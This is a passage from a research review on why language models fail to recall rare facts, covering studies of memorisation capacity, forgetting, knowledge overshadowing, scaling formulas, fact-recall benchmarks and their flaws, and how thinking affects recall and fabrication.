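| One-eighth useful | 300 | 0.33 | 20 billion |
| One-eighth useful | 100 | 0.05 | 130 billion |

The junk reduces the useful information that a model stores by a factor of about 2.6 at 1,000 exposures and by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. With the junk present, storing the same phone numbers takes about 15 times as many parameters at 100 exposures as at 1,000. Most web text is less informative than a biography, so the lower rows are probably closer to real training. The last column shows orders of magnitude at best, because it extrapolates from invented biographies in models of at most 500 million parameters to phone numbers in a commercial model.

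Capacity could still be a constraint for a model meant to know everything. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. But for phone numbers, getting enough exposure is much harder than having enough capacity. If one sentence with a name and a number takes 20 tokens, stating 200 million numbers 1,000 times each would take four trillion tokens. That is more than half of the 7.4 trillion that OLMo's developers used for all of its training. A village museum's phone number probably appears on a handful of pages, far fewer than even the 100 exposures in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

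### Forgetting between exposures

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how models learn facts that appear only a few times in training. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars under its prime minister, Zorgon. They then continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on OLMo's usual data with these passages mixed in. They trained some models on each passage ten times in identical form, others on ten differently worded versions, and others on each passage only once. The repeated exposures were 100 training steps apart, where a step is one update to the parameters after the model processes a batch of text.

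After every training step, Chang and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the correct endings of sentences about the invented facts. Some sentences came straight from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements. The probability rose sharply soon after each exposure, then began to fall as the model trained on other text. With repeated exposures, each rise started from a slightly higher level than the last. In this account, a model learns a fact by accumulating small gains, losing part of each before the next exposure.

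The model forgot fastest at first, and the share of the gain it retained fell by about the same amount each time the number of steps since the last exposure doubled. Identical copies produced larger gains than reworded passages, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the results were similar. When a fact seems to be on many web pages because websites have copied one another, the extra copies may therefore be less useful than one would expect from their number.

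From these curves, Chang and colleagues estimated how long a gain would take to disappear completely. They propose that facts have a learnability threshold, a gap between exposures beyond which the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long training continues. Well-known facts come up often enough to stay below the threshold. The threshold also depends on batch size. When the researchers used batches one sixteenth of the normal size, the estimated time to complete forgetting became dozens of times shorter.

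A real fact that ten documents state in a collection of 7.4 trillion tokens appears once every 740 billion tokens on average. At OLMo's batch size of roughly four million tokens, that is a gap of about 180,000 training steps, compared with 100 in the experiment. Chang and colleagues did not track the invented facts for nearly that long, so the threshold is an extrapolation, and they present it as a hypothesis. They also measured probabilities rather than the answers a model would give.

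The largest model tested by Kandpal and colleagues still correctly answered about a quarter of the questions that had around ten relevant documents, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp threshold beyond which nothing remains. Some of those answers may have been lucky or well-informed guesses, but gradual forgetting seems to fit the evidence better.

In the experiment, models already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure to a fact than models trained on 170 billion. A model doesn't seem to get better at learning facts as training goes on, so more text helps with a rare fact mainly if it states that fact again. The larger model did gain more from each exposure than the smaller one.

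### Common facts that displace rare ones

A model can also get a rare fact wrong because it has learned a similar but more common one too well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this knowledge overshadowing. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, they introduce it with the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. So much text connects North Korea with its leader that the word "singer" had, in effect, no influence on the answer. Similarly, a model asked for a village museum's opening hours could give those of a national museum that shares most of its name.

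In overshadowing, the model gives the right answer to a different question that shares most of its words with the one it received. In the Bell Labs error, by contrast, GPT-J chose a company that often appeared with the subject of the question. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), detects overshadowing by removing the less common part of the question, here "singer", and checking whether the probabilities of the possible answers change. If they barely change, the model was probably ignoring that part.

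To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models on made-up sequences of tokens in which every statement was true by construction. The statements came in pairs of groups that shared most of their tokens but had different answers, and one group was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. When the researchers gave a model the beginning of a statement from the rarer group, it often gave the more common group's answer. The rate of these errors rose in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio between the groups, so raising the ratio from 2:1 to 20:1 would add about as many errors as raising it from 5:1 to 50:1.

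Errors also became more common when the distinguishing part of the statement was short compared with the shared part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only the word "singer" distinguishes the question from ones about other famous people. Many rare facts have this problem. The name of a village may be all that distinguishes a sentence about its museum, surgery or town hall from sentences about thousands of others.

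Unlike forgetting, which depends on how often a fact appears in training, overshadowing depends on how common the fact is compared with similar facts. A model could in principle see a fact many times and still get it wrong if a similar fact appeared a hundred times as often. Overshadowing would also explain some errors that look invented, since the wrong answer may be a true fact about something else.

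Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that the rarer information remains in the model. Their method compares the model's predictions with and without certain words of the question, then raises the probability of answers that depend on those words. Without further training, this improved accuracy by 27.9% on their own test of overshadowing and by 13.1% and 18.3% on two existing tests, in which a model has to follow the text in its prompt instead of a familiar phrase or remembered fact. Those two existing tests provide little evidence about rare facts, because the correct answer doesn't have to come from the model's parameters.

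Zhang and colleagues found that overshadowing became worse as models grew from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models are better at finding general patterns and therefore more likely to apply a common pattern to an exception. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) offers a similar explanation, but treats the ratio between common and rare facts as the main cause. Zhang and colleagues divided the rate of overshadowing errors by the rate at which the model recalled the common facts, in data designed to produce this kind of confusion. Larger models could therefore still answer more questions about rare facts correctly overall, as the BLOOM models did. The result does suggest that when a larger model gets such a question wrong, it may more often give a well-known fact in place of the rare one.

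## Do larger models fix rare facts?

Larger models recall more rare facts than smaller ones, but each further gain takes a bigger increase in size than the last, as Kandpal and colleagues found with the BLOOM models. Two 2026 studies tested this pattern on dozens of newer models. One also combined model size and rarity in a single formula, which gives a rough estimate of how much larger a model must be to recall facts about a rarer subject.

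### Size and rarity in one formula

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten academic references on each of 24 topics. The topics came in six groups of four, each running from broad to narrow. The education group went from "education", which has 5.9 million works in the scholarly database OpenAlex, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", which has 32. The researchers couldn't see the models' training data, so they used the number of works in OpenAlex as a rough measure of how much text each model had seen on a topic.

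References suit this kind of study because software can check them. SourceVerify searched several catalogues for each of the 8,913 references and compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier. Correct details raised a reference's score and contradicted ones lowered it. A language model also scored each reference for relevance, and multiplying the two scores gave a quality score between 0 and 1. Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded SourceVerify, so his co-authors evaluated its accuracy without him. In their evaluation, SourceVerify's ratings matched those of human reviewers 94% of the time, and it never classified a fabricated reference as real.

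Smith and colleagues fitted their formula to 16 models with between one and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log P + 0.46 log S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and the logarithms are base 10. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. It flattens out at both ends, so extra parameters make little difference when a model's score on a topic is already very high or very low.

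A model should score 0.5 on a topic when the expression in brackets is zero. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the size term is 1.48 × log 70, or about 2.73, so the other term must be 2.46. Dividing by 0.46 gives log S = 5.35, or about 220,000 works. The same calculation gives about 780 works for a model with 405 billion parameters and about 240 million for one with eight billion, which is far more than OpenAlex has on any of the 24 topics.

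We can also turn the calculation round and ask how many parameters a topic requires.

| Works on the topic | Parameters for a score of 0.5 | Parameters for a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 44 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| 10,000 | 180 billion | 5.6 trillion |
| 100 | 770 billion | 23 trillion |

Each tenfold drop in the number of works on a topic roughly doubles the size a model needs for the same score. Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 30 times as many parameters, whatever the topic. Figures above 405 billion parameters are extrapolations, because the formula is based on models no larger than that.

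The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores between combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and the number of works adds another 18 percentage points. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, a model of the same size from another company, scored 0.05. A newer version can also do worse than an older one of the same size, as when Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61.

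### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain the shape of the formula with superposition. A model represents each thing it has learned as a direction in a space with many dimensions. If it has learned more things than the space has dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so some overlap. When the model recalls one fact, it also picks up a little of every other fact whose direction overlaps with it.

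Two random directions in a space with N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the overlap. A larger model has more dimensions, and therefore less noise from overlap. Training on a fact more often strengthens its signal. In this account, a model recalls a fact if its signal is stronger than the noise, and more parameters and more text both improve the signal-to-noise ratio.

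Smith and colleagues assume that the number of useful dimensions grows as a power of P and that signal strength grows as a power of S. Combined with Zipf's law, these assumptions make the share of facts a model can recall proportional to a power of P times a power of S. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is why the formula adds a size term to a rarity term. S has a weaker effect than one might expect because additional papers on a topic mostly introduce new facts instead of repeating old ones.

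The experiment can't test these assumptions separately. Smith and colleagues chose σ because it keeps scores between 0 and 1, and don't claim to have derived it. Other explanations could fit the same curve. For instance, Chang and colleagues found that larger models gain more from each exposure to a fact, which might produce a similar relationship without any overlap between directions.

If larger models can pick up weaker signals, the extra papers they recall should be less famous, and the results also match this prediction. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B named had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest models could recall almost nothing. Eight of the nine political science references that Llama 3.2 1B produced were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

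### How far the formula can be trusted on rare topics

The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. Their printed coefficients give about 33 trillion, because a score of 0.90 requires the expression in brackets to equal 2.20, so log P = (2.20 + 5.19 − 0.69)/1.48 = 4.52. Rounding in the coefficients could raise the estimate to about 35 trillion, but not to 50 trillion.

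Both figures are at least 80 times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula. For rare questions, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated to more than 10^18 parameters, at least 20,000 times either figure. The two studies used different tasks, so their estimates don't contradict each other, but such a wide gap is a good reason not to treat either study's estimate as a forecast.

The score of 0.43, which comes from at most ten references, is also less typical than it looks. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.85 over all the topics, and its scores had almost no correlation with the number of works (0.02). Smith and colleagues suggest that the model does so well on most topics that any effect of rarity is hard to detect. That is plausible, but it means the low score on rural dropout is an exception rather than the end of a steady decline.

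Narrow topics are also harder because they have fewer right answers. A model asked for ten works on a topic with a million can list the ones it recalls most reliably, but on a topic with 32 it must name almost a third of them or stray from the topic. Some of the apparent effect of rarity may therefore come from having fewer right answers to choose from, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that S mixes the two. The freedom to choose also makes every model look more reliable than it would in ordinary use, because most people who look something up want a particular fact.

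### Questions at seven levels of obscurity

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests recall of particular facts. The first version, released in April 2026, had 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Most of the harder questions are about computer scientists or places and institutions in Wikidata. Founding years are a common subject, partly because they don't change. When Li checked the obscure Wikidata entries against other sources, about 95% of founding years matched, but only 25% of company headquarters did. Often the company had moved.

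Li tested 93 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by an average of 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, but the gain varied greatly between tiers.

| Tier | Example | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Norway | 7 points |
| 2 | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14 points |
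| 3 | The founding year of Hunan Normal University | 28 points |
| 4 | The founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 30 points |
| 5 | The founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine | 22 points |
| 6 | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 8 points |
| 7 | The country in which Tadekho Hill lies | 2 points |

Nearly all models can answer the first-tier questions, so larger models can do little better. In the last two tiers, even the largest open-weight models are usually wrong. Size helps mostly in the tiers between, as in Smith and colleagues' curve.

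The logarithm of model size explained 91% of the variation in overall accuracy (R² = 0.91). This is much higher than the 60% that Smith and colleagues found in *Predictable Confabulations*, but they fitted scores that each came from about ten references, while Li averaged each model's results over more than a thousand questions. When Smith and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all topics, size alone explained 79%.

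### Problems with the test

The close fit is partly due to how Li chose the questions. Six "landmark" models of increasing size answered every candidate question, and the smallest one to get it right determined its tier. Li dropped any question that a smaller landmark answered correctly and a larger one didn't, which removed about 15% of the candidates.

Li justified the filter by saying that such reversals usually come from ambiguous wording or mistakes in the answer key. Some surely do, and small models will also make a few lucky guesses. But the filter also removes any question on which larger models really are worse, which might happen if common facts displace rare ones more strongly in larger models. The test therefore can't measure how often that happens, and it makes the benefit of size look more consistent than it is. Li also refitted the trend with each model left out in turn, and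 the result hardly changed. This rules out a single model driving the trend, but not an effect of the filter, because every refit used the same questions.

Li did not select the short factual questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA test. On that test, model size explained 90% of the variation in the scores developers had published for ten open-weight models. The sample is small, but the result makes it unlikely that the filter created the whole trend.

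Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found two other problems with the first version. It deducted a point for each wrong answer, and the paper stated that a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code replaced negative scores with zero. This mostly helped small models, which guessed wrongly on many hard questions, so the gain from size looked smaller than it was. They also flagged 131 questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. In a quarter of the questions about computer scientists, at least two established researchers shared the name.

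These errors mattered most for the paper's best-known results, its estimates of the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. Li had used the trend to estimate a model's size from its accuracy. With both problems corrected, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC don't have much confidence in the lower figure either. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without review, and agreed that giving a single estimate would not be honest. A July 2026 revision stopped deducting points, removed 89 questions and gave a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

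The trend among models of known size changed much less. Sturb and LawrenceC's corrections lowered R² from 0.917 to 0.815, and Li's revision raised it to 0.91. The slope and the estimates for models of undisclosed size depend heavily on the scoring method, but scores rose with model size under every version.

### Newer models and models with many experts

Small new models often match much larger old ones on tests of reasoning. One widely cited estimate, the densing law, is that the capability of a given number of parameters doubles about every three and a half months. If that applied to rare facts, developers could wait for better training methods instead of building larger models.

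Li found no sign of such rapid progress in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 0.13 percentage points a month, compared with the 1.29 points that the densing law predicts. Sturb and LawrenceC reached the same conclusion using several analyses of the first version of the data. That version scored a wrong answer below a refusal, so more frequent refusals are unlikely to be masking an increase in newer models' knowledge.

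The result doesn't rule out slow improvement. At the upper end of Li's confidence interval, 0.33 points a month, a year of progress would help almost as much as doubling a model's size. The densing law implies that a year of progress would help as much as making the model more than ten times larger.

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters, the active ones, process each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time. Across the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's data, total parameter count explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while active parameter count explained only 41%. This makes sense if models store facts across all their experts.

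Sturb and LawrenceC point out that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, which is too little variation to explain much. When they compared each parameter count with the size implied by a model's accuracy, the total count matched only modestly better, with a typical error of 1.49 times, against 1.69 for the active count. Two models in *Predictable Confabulations* allow a more direct comparison. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick both have 17 billion active parameters, but Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick 400 billion. Scout scored 0.21 for its references and Maverick scored 0.61.

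The computation for each token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, so a developer can add experts to store more facts without proportionally increasing the computation for each answer. All the parameters still take up memory, though.

### Knowing more without inventing less

Larger models also make different mistakes. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to recognise the subject of a question in 55% of cases, compared with 12% for larger commercial models. Errors about specific details fell by only about 25%. A model can therefore correctly describe what a village museum is and where it stands, but still give the wrong opening date.

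*AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that accuracy rose with size among open-weight models, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Some small models, including a nine-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, scored better overall than others of similar or larger size. Recalling more facts and guessing less about unknown ones seem to be partly separate skills.

The difference is especially clear when a model must recognise that something doesn't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that contained traps. Many involved a mathematically impossible task or a software package (ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry) that nobody had published. Invented package names are a security risk because an attacker can register one and wait for people to install it.

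One request was for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a JavaScript package that does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, gave an installation command, made-up configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. The table shows how often models of different sizes wrote code based on something impossible or nonexistent.

| Parameters | Impossible or contradictory tasks | Plausible but nonexistent packages and features | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
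|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models improved much more on impossible tasks than on nonexistent packages. The modest improvement on packages may be partly due to compression rather than size, since Dasu and colleagues ran the models of up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form and the larger ones at full precision. Two OpenAI models from the same family, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, invented packages and features at almost the same rate, 79% and 80%.

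The exception was MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, which did so in only 31% of cases. It generated unusually long thinking before its answers, and on 28 of 361 requests it used up its output allowance before answering. Eight of those requests were ordinary tasks that it could have completed.

The earlier study *Importing Phantoms* (2025) reported that larger models invent fewer packages, with a correlation of −0.54 between model size and invention rate. Dasu and colleagues found a similar correlation of −0.47 for nonexistent packages and features, though with only 17 models it was not quite statistically significant. The studies disagree less than they seem to, because a correlation measures how consistently the rate falls with size, not how far.

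We would expect this weak effect if models have learned only some of the real packages. A model that has learned neither can't tell an invented package from a real one that few people use. An unfamiliar name is good evidence that a package doesn't exist only if the model has learned nearly all the real ones. Misspelled names are easier to catch because the correct name is often well known, and models accepted only 14% of them. The requests in this test are also worded as if the package exists, so the rates would probably be lower if users simply asked whether it did.

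### The price of wider coverage

A larger model mainly recalls more of the moderately obscure facts, but it still misses most of the very obscure ones. In Li's tests, no model correctly answered more than 28% of the questions in the most obscure tier, and some of those answers were probably guesses.

Each gain in accuracy takes more parameters than the one before. On Li's trend, growing from 10 to 100 billion parameters adds about 16 points of accuracy, and so does growing from 100 billion to one trillion. The first step takes 90 billion extra parameters and the second takes 900 billion, so each point requires ten times as many. Rarer facts also take more parameters to store, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored fewer bits per parameter when they saw each fact less often. A developer who keeps scaling up therefore needs more and more parameters to add facts that fewer and fewer people are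 likely to ask about.

*Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) reports that leading models store nearly all the facts they were tested on but fail to recall many of them, so better recall may be another way to widen coverage besides adding parameters. For facts a model never learned, which may include a village museum's phone number, making the model larger is expensive and may not work.

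## Is a missing fact absent from the model, or stored and not recalled?

A model that gives the wrong opening year for a village museum may never have stored the right one, or may have stored it but failed to recall it for that particular question. A user can't tell these failures apart, but they have different remedies. Supplying a missing fact takes more training text or a larger model. The model might recall a stored fact if the user rephrases the question, or if it generates some reasoning before answering.

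### A stored fact can be out of reach

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) deliberately caused a model to store facts but fail to recall them. They trained two copies of a small model (410 million parameters) on the capitals of invented countries. One copy saw these facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B". The other also saw them as questions, commands and other forms. Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

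Both copies of the model could complete the new statements more than 99% of the time. But when the request looked like an entry in a list ("- Capital of X:"), which neither had seen in training, the copy trained only on statements never gave the right capital, while the other gave it 97.7% of the time. Training the statement-only copy four times as long on the new facts made no difference. Then, just before that copy answered a list request, Jang and colleagues replaced its internal state with the one that a statement produces. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%, so the capitals were already stored in the model.

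Commercial models have trained on far more varied text, so a change of punctuation is unlikely to make them fail in this way. The experiment proves that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it, but it doesn't show how often this happens in large models.

### Testing one fact with ten questions

Calderon, Yona and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion tried to measure whether facts missing from 13 models' answers were absent from the models or stored but not recalled. They built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Outsiders can't inspect the parameters of most commercial models, so the test defines storage and recall by what a model can do.

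One example is the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The source text mentions the band before the club, so Oasis is the subject and the club is the object. The model first gets the text that comes before the club's name and has to continue it. It then gets the same text with the last sentence replaced by a question about the club. If it passes either task, it encodes the fact.

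The model gets four more questions without the text. Two are direct questions, which ask for the object and differ only in wording ("Where did Oasis play their first show?"). The other two are reverse questions, which ask for the subject ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). A model knows the fact only if it passes all four. The last four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

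Each model answered every question eight times, and another language model graded the answers. To pass a question, a model had to get more than half of its gradable answers right. The encoding tasks ran without thinking, so the model could not work out the answer step by step. The other questions ran both with and without thinking. The results place each fact in one of five profiles.

| Profile | Passes an encoding task? | Passes all four questions? |
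|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No, even with thinking |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

The last profile covers educated guesses. A model that hadn't stored the Oasis fact might still infer that a new Manchester band probably started at a well-known Manchester club.

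### What the models had stored

The table gives the results for six of the models, as percentages of all facts except in the last column.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Share of encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65% |
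| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded nearly every fact, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 25 to 33%.) In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered between 40% and 65% of the facts that were encoded but not recalled without it, and less than 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded.

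Calderon and Yona also compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

These figures split q, the chance that a model recalls a fact as it stood at the effective cutoff, into the chance that it stored the fact and the chance that it recalls a stored fact. For Gemini 3 Pro, q is about 0.60 for rare facts (0.945 × 0.633) and about 0.84 for popular ones. If the model had stored rare facts as often as popular ones, q for rare facts would be only 0.63. If it had instead recalled stored rare facts as often as stored popular ones, q would be 0.80. On this test, most of the gap between rare and popular facts comes from recall.

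The paper also concludes that making a model larger improves what it stores but not necessarily what it can recall. The Gemma results don't really support the second half of that claim, because size seems to have improved recall too. The smallest model directly recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the largest, with 27 billion parameters, recalled 47%. Recall failures make up a larger share of all facts in the largest model than in the smallest, but mainly because the largest has stored many more facts that it could fail to recall.

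### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks that give it a lot of help, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions without help. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass at least one of two 99% of the time, but all four only 66% of the time. That gap is about as large as the gaps found in real models, even though this hypothetical model has no special difficulty with recall.

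Calderon and Yona argue that one success is enough to show that a fact is encoded, but that real knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks, so they count a fact as recalled only if the model passes all four questions. That is reasonable, but most people ask a question once, in one direction. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and all four questions for only 65%. Counting only the direct questions would therefore cut its recall failures from 35% of encoded facts to 17%. It failed in both directions on only about 8%.

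The pass mark matters less, since the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts when they had to get every gradable answer right, and thinking still recovered more than 10% of all facts. The wording of the questions made no significant difference. About half of GPT-5's gap therefore seems to come from requiring success in both directions, and the rest would remain under a more ordinary definition of knowing a fact.

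### Reverse questions

A model that has learned "A is B" from text may be unable to answer "A" when asked what B is, a difficulty researchers call the reversal curse. GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for 74% of encoded facts, nine percentage points below its result on direct questions.

Calderon and Yona conclude that models store the link in both directions, rather than only one, and struggle with reverse questions only because they fail to recall it. Their evidence is that the difficulty disappeared when the questions were multiple choice. Nine of the 13 models then did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well.

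But when a multiple-choice question lists Oasis as an option, a model can check where each band first played, which uses the link in its original direction. The encoding tasks also test only that direction, since they always ask for the object. A model could therefore pass all of these tests without having stored anything that leads from the club to the band. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two, but this could happen whether or not the model had stored the reverse link, because a model can also list possible bands in its thinking and check them one by one.

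### Clues in the source text

The encoding tasks may also overstate what models have stored, because the text before the missing name has a median length of 100 words and may narrow the possibilities considerably. One WikiProfile question asks which institution received the fossil "Apex" on loan in December 2024. After a paragraph about the fossil, a model trained on enough related facts might guess the answer, the American Museum of Natural History, even if its training data didn't cover the loan.

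Calderon and Yona used a language model to filter out facts that were easy to guess, and the smallest Gemma model scored 14%, so the answers can rarely be guessed from the text alone. But a larger model has learned more about the world, so it guesses better from the same clues. Testing the models on similar passages about events after their training cutoffs would show how much guessing contributes to their scores.

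A much smaller clue can also lead a model to the right answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open-weight models the first token of the correct answer and let them complete it. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made every model less accurate.

This doesn't prove that the models had stored the answers, because the first token is a clue. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a place or a person, and gave the model both the right first token and the one from the other question. They chose pairs in which the model had originally given the two tokens about the same probability, and used only questions where the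 right first token was not among its top candidates.

Four models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is good evidence that the models had some relevant information, but not necessarily the whole fact. A model that has stored only that a painter was Russian may also continue the first syllable of a Russian name more confidently.

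### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking before answering can help a language model recall a fact, such as the club where a band first played, though the reason is less obvious than in mathematics, where each step builds on the last. When Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, forced three models to skip their thinking, accuracy on two sets of factual questions fell by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The drop ranged from 14.9 points for a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on TriviaQA to less than one point for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

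Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons for the benefit. One is that more tokens allow more computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, whose questions follow simple templates. A single copy of the sentence helped less. On SimpleQA Verified, longer filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, then results got worse.

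The other reason is that recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to produce. With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off again and gave the model the facts from its list, without the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. It still answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

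Both effects suggest that the model had stored the answer, since neither adds outside information. Gekhman and colleagues also found no sign that thinking helped more on multi-step questions than on simple ones. Some of the gain may still come from better guesses, because listing related facts also helps the model rule out wrong answers.

Thinking may also help more when a model has been trained to do it. Calderon and Yona prompted the Gemma models, which had no such special training, to reason step by step. The models then more often produced at least one right answer in eight attempts, but less often gave the right answer consistently. Models trained to think improved on both measures.

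### When thinking adds fabrication

A model can also generate false claims in its thinking and then rely on them. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when all the facts were correct and 32.2% when at least one was wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%.

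Hard questions probably account for much of this difference, because they lead to errors in both the thinking and the answer. The researchers therefore compared different attempts at the same question, and attempts with wrong facts in the thinking still reached the right answer less often. They fitted a line whose slope would ideally be 1 if wrong facts had no effect, and got slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. Random variation also lowers the slope, and some questions had as few as ten attempts of each kind, so the true effect may be smaller.

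Thinking sometimes leads a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports such cases for Qwen3 models on TriviaQA. It suggests that when a model is unsure of a fact, further thinking adds no evidence and may lead it to confuse one person or place with another.

Researchers disagree about whether thinking models fabricate more overall. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on things that don't exist, found that thinking models fabricated more often than others. But letting a model think for longer did not raise the rate, and one OpenAI model fabricated less at its medium thinking setting than at its low one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer thinking reduced fabrication in some models and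 increased it in others.

The training that teaches models to think may do more than the thinking itself to make them answer questions about things they never learned. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, makes it less likely to abstain. This effect would occur however long the model thought about each question.

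### Facts too obscure for WikiProfile

One test showed that leading models have stored nearly everything, but in Li's results, accuracy on obscure facts depended strongly on the number of parameters. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the tests used different facts.

Calderon and Yona looked for "facts that are likely encoded by LLMs" so that they could measure encoding even in small models. Wikipedia suited this purpose because developers tend to favour it as training data and other websites often copy its opening paragraphs. Calderon and Yona also dropped any fact if a web search gave several answers or an unclear one. Even their rare facts are therefore quite well documented compared with most of the long tail, much of which has no Wikipedia page. Li's harder questions go much further into that tail.

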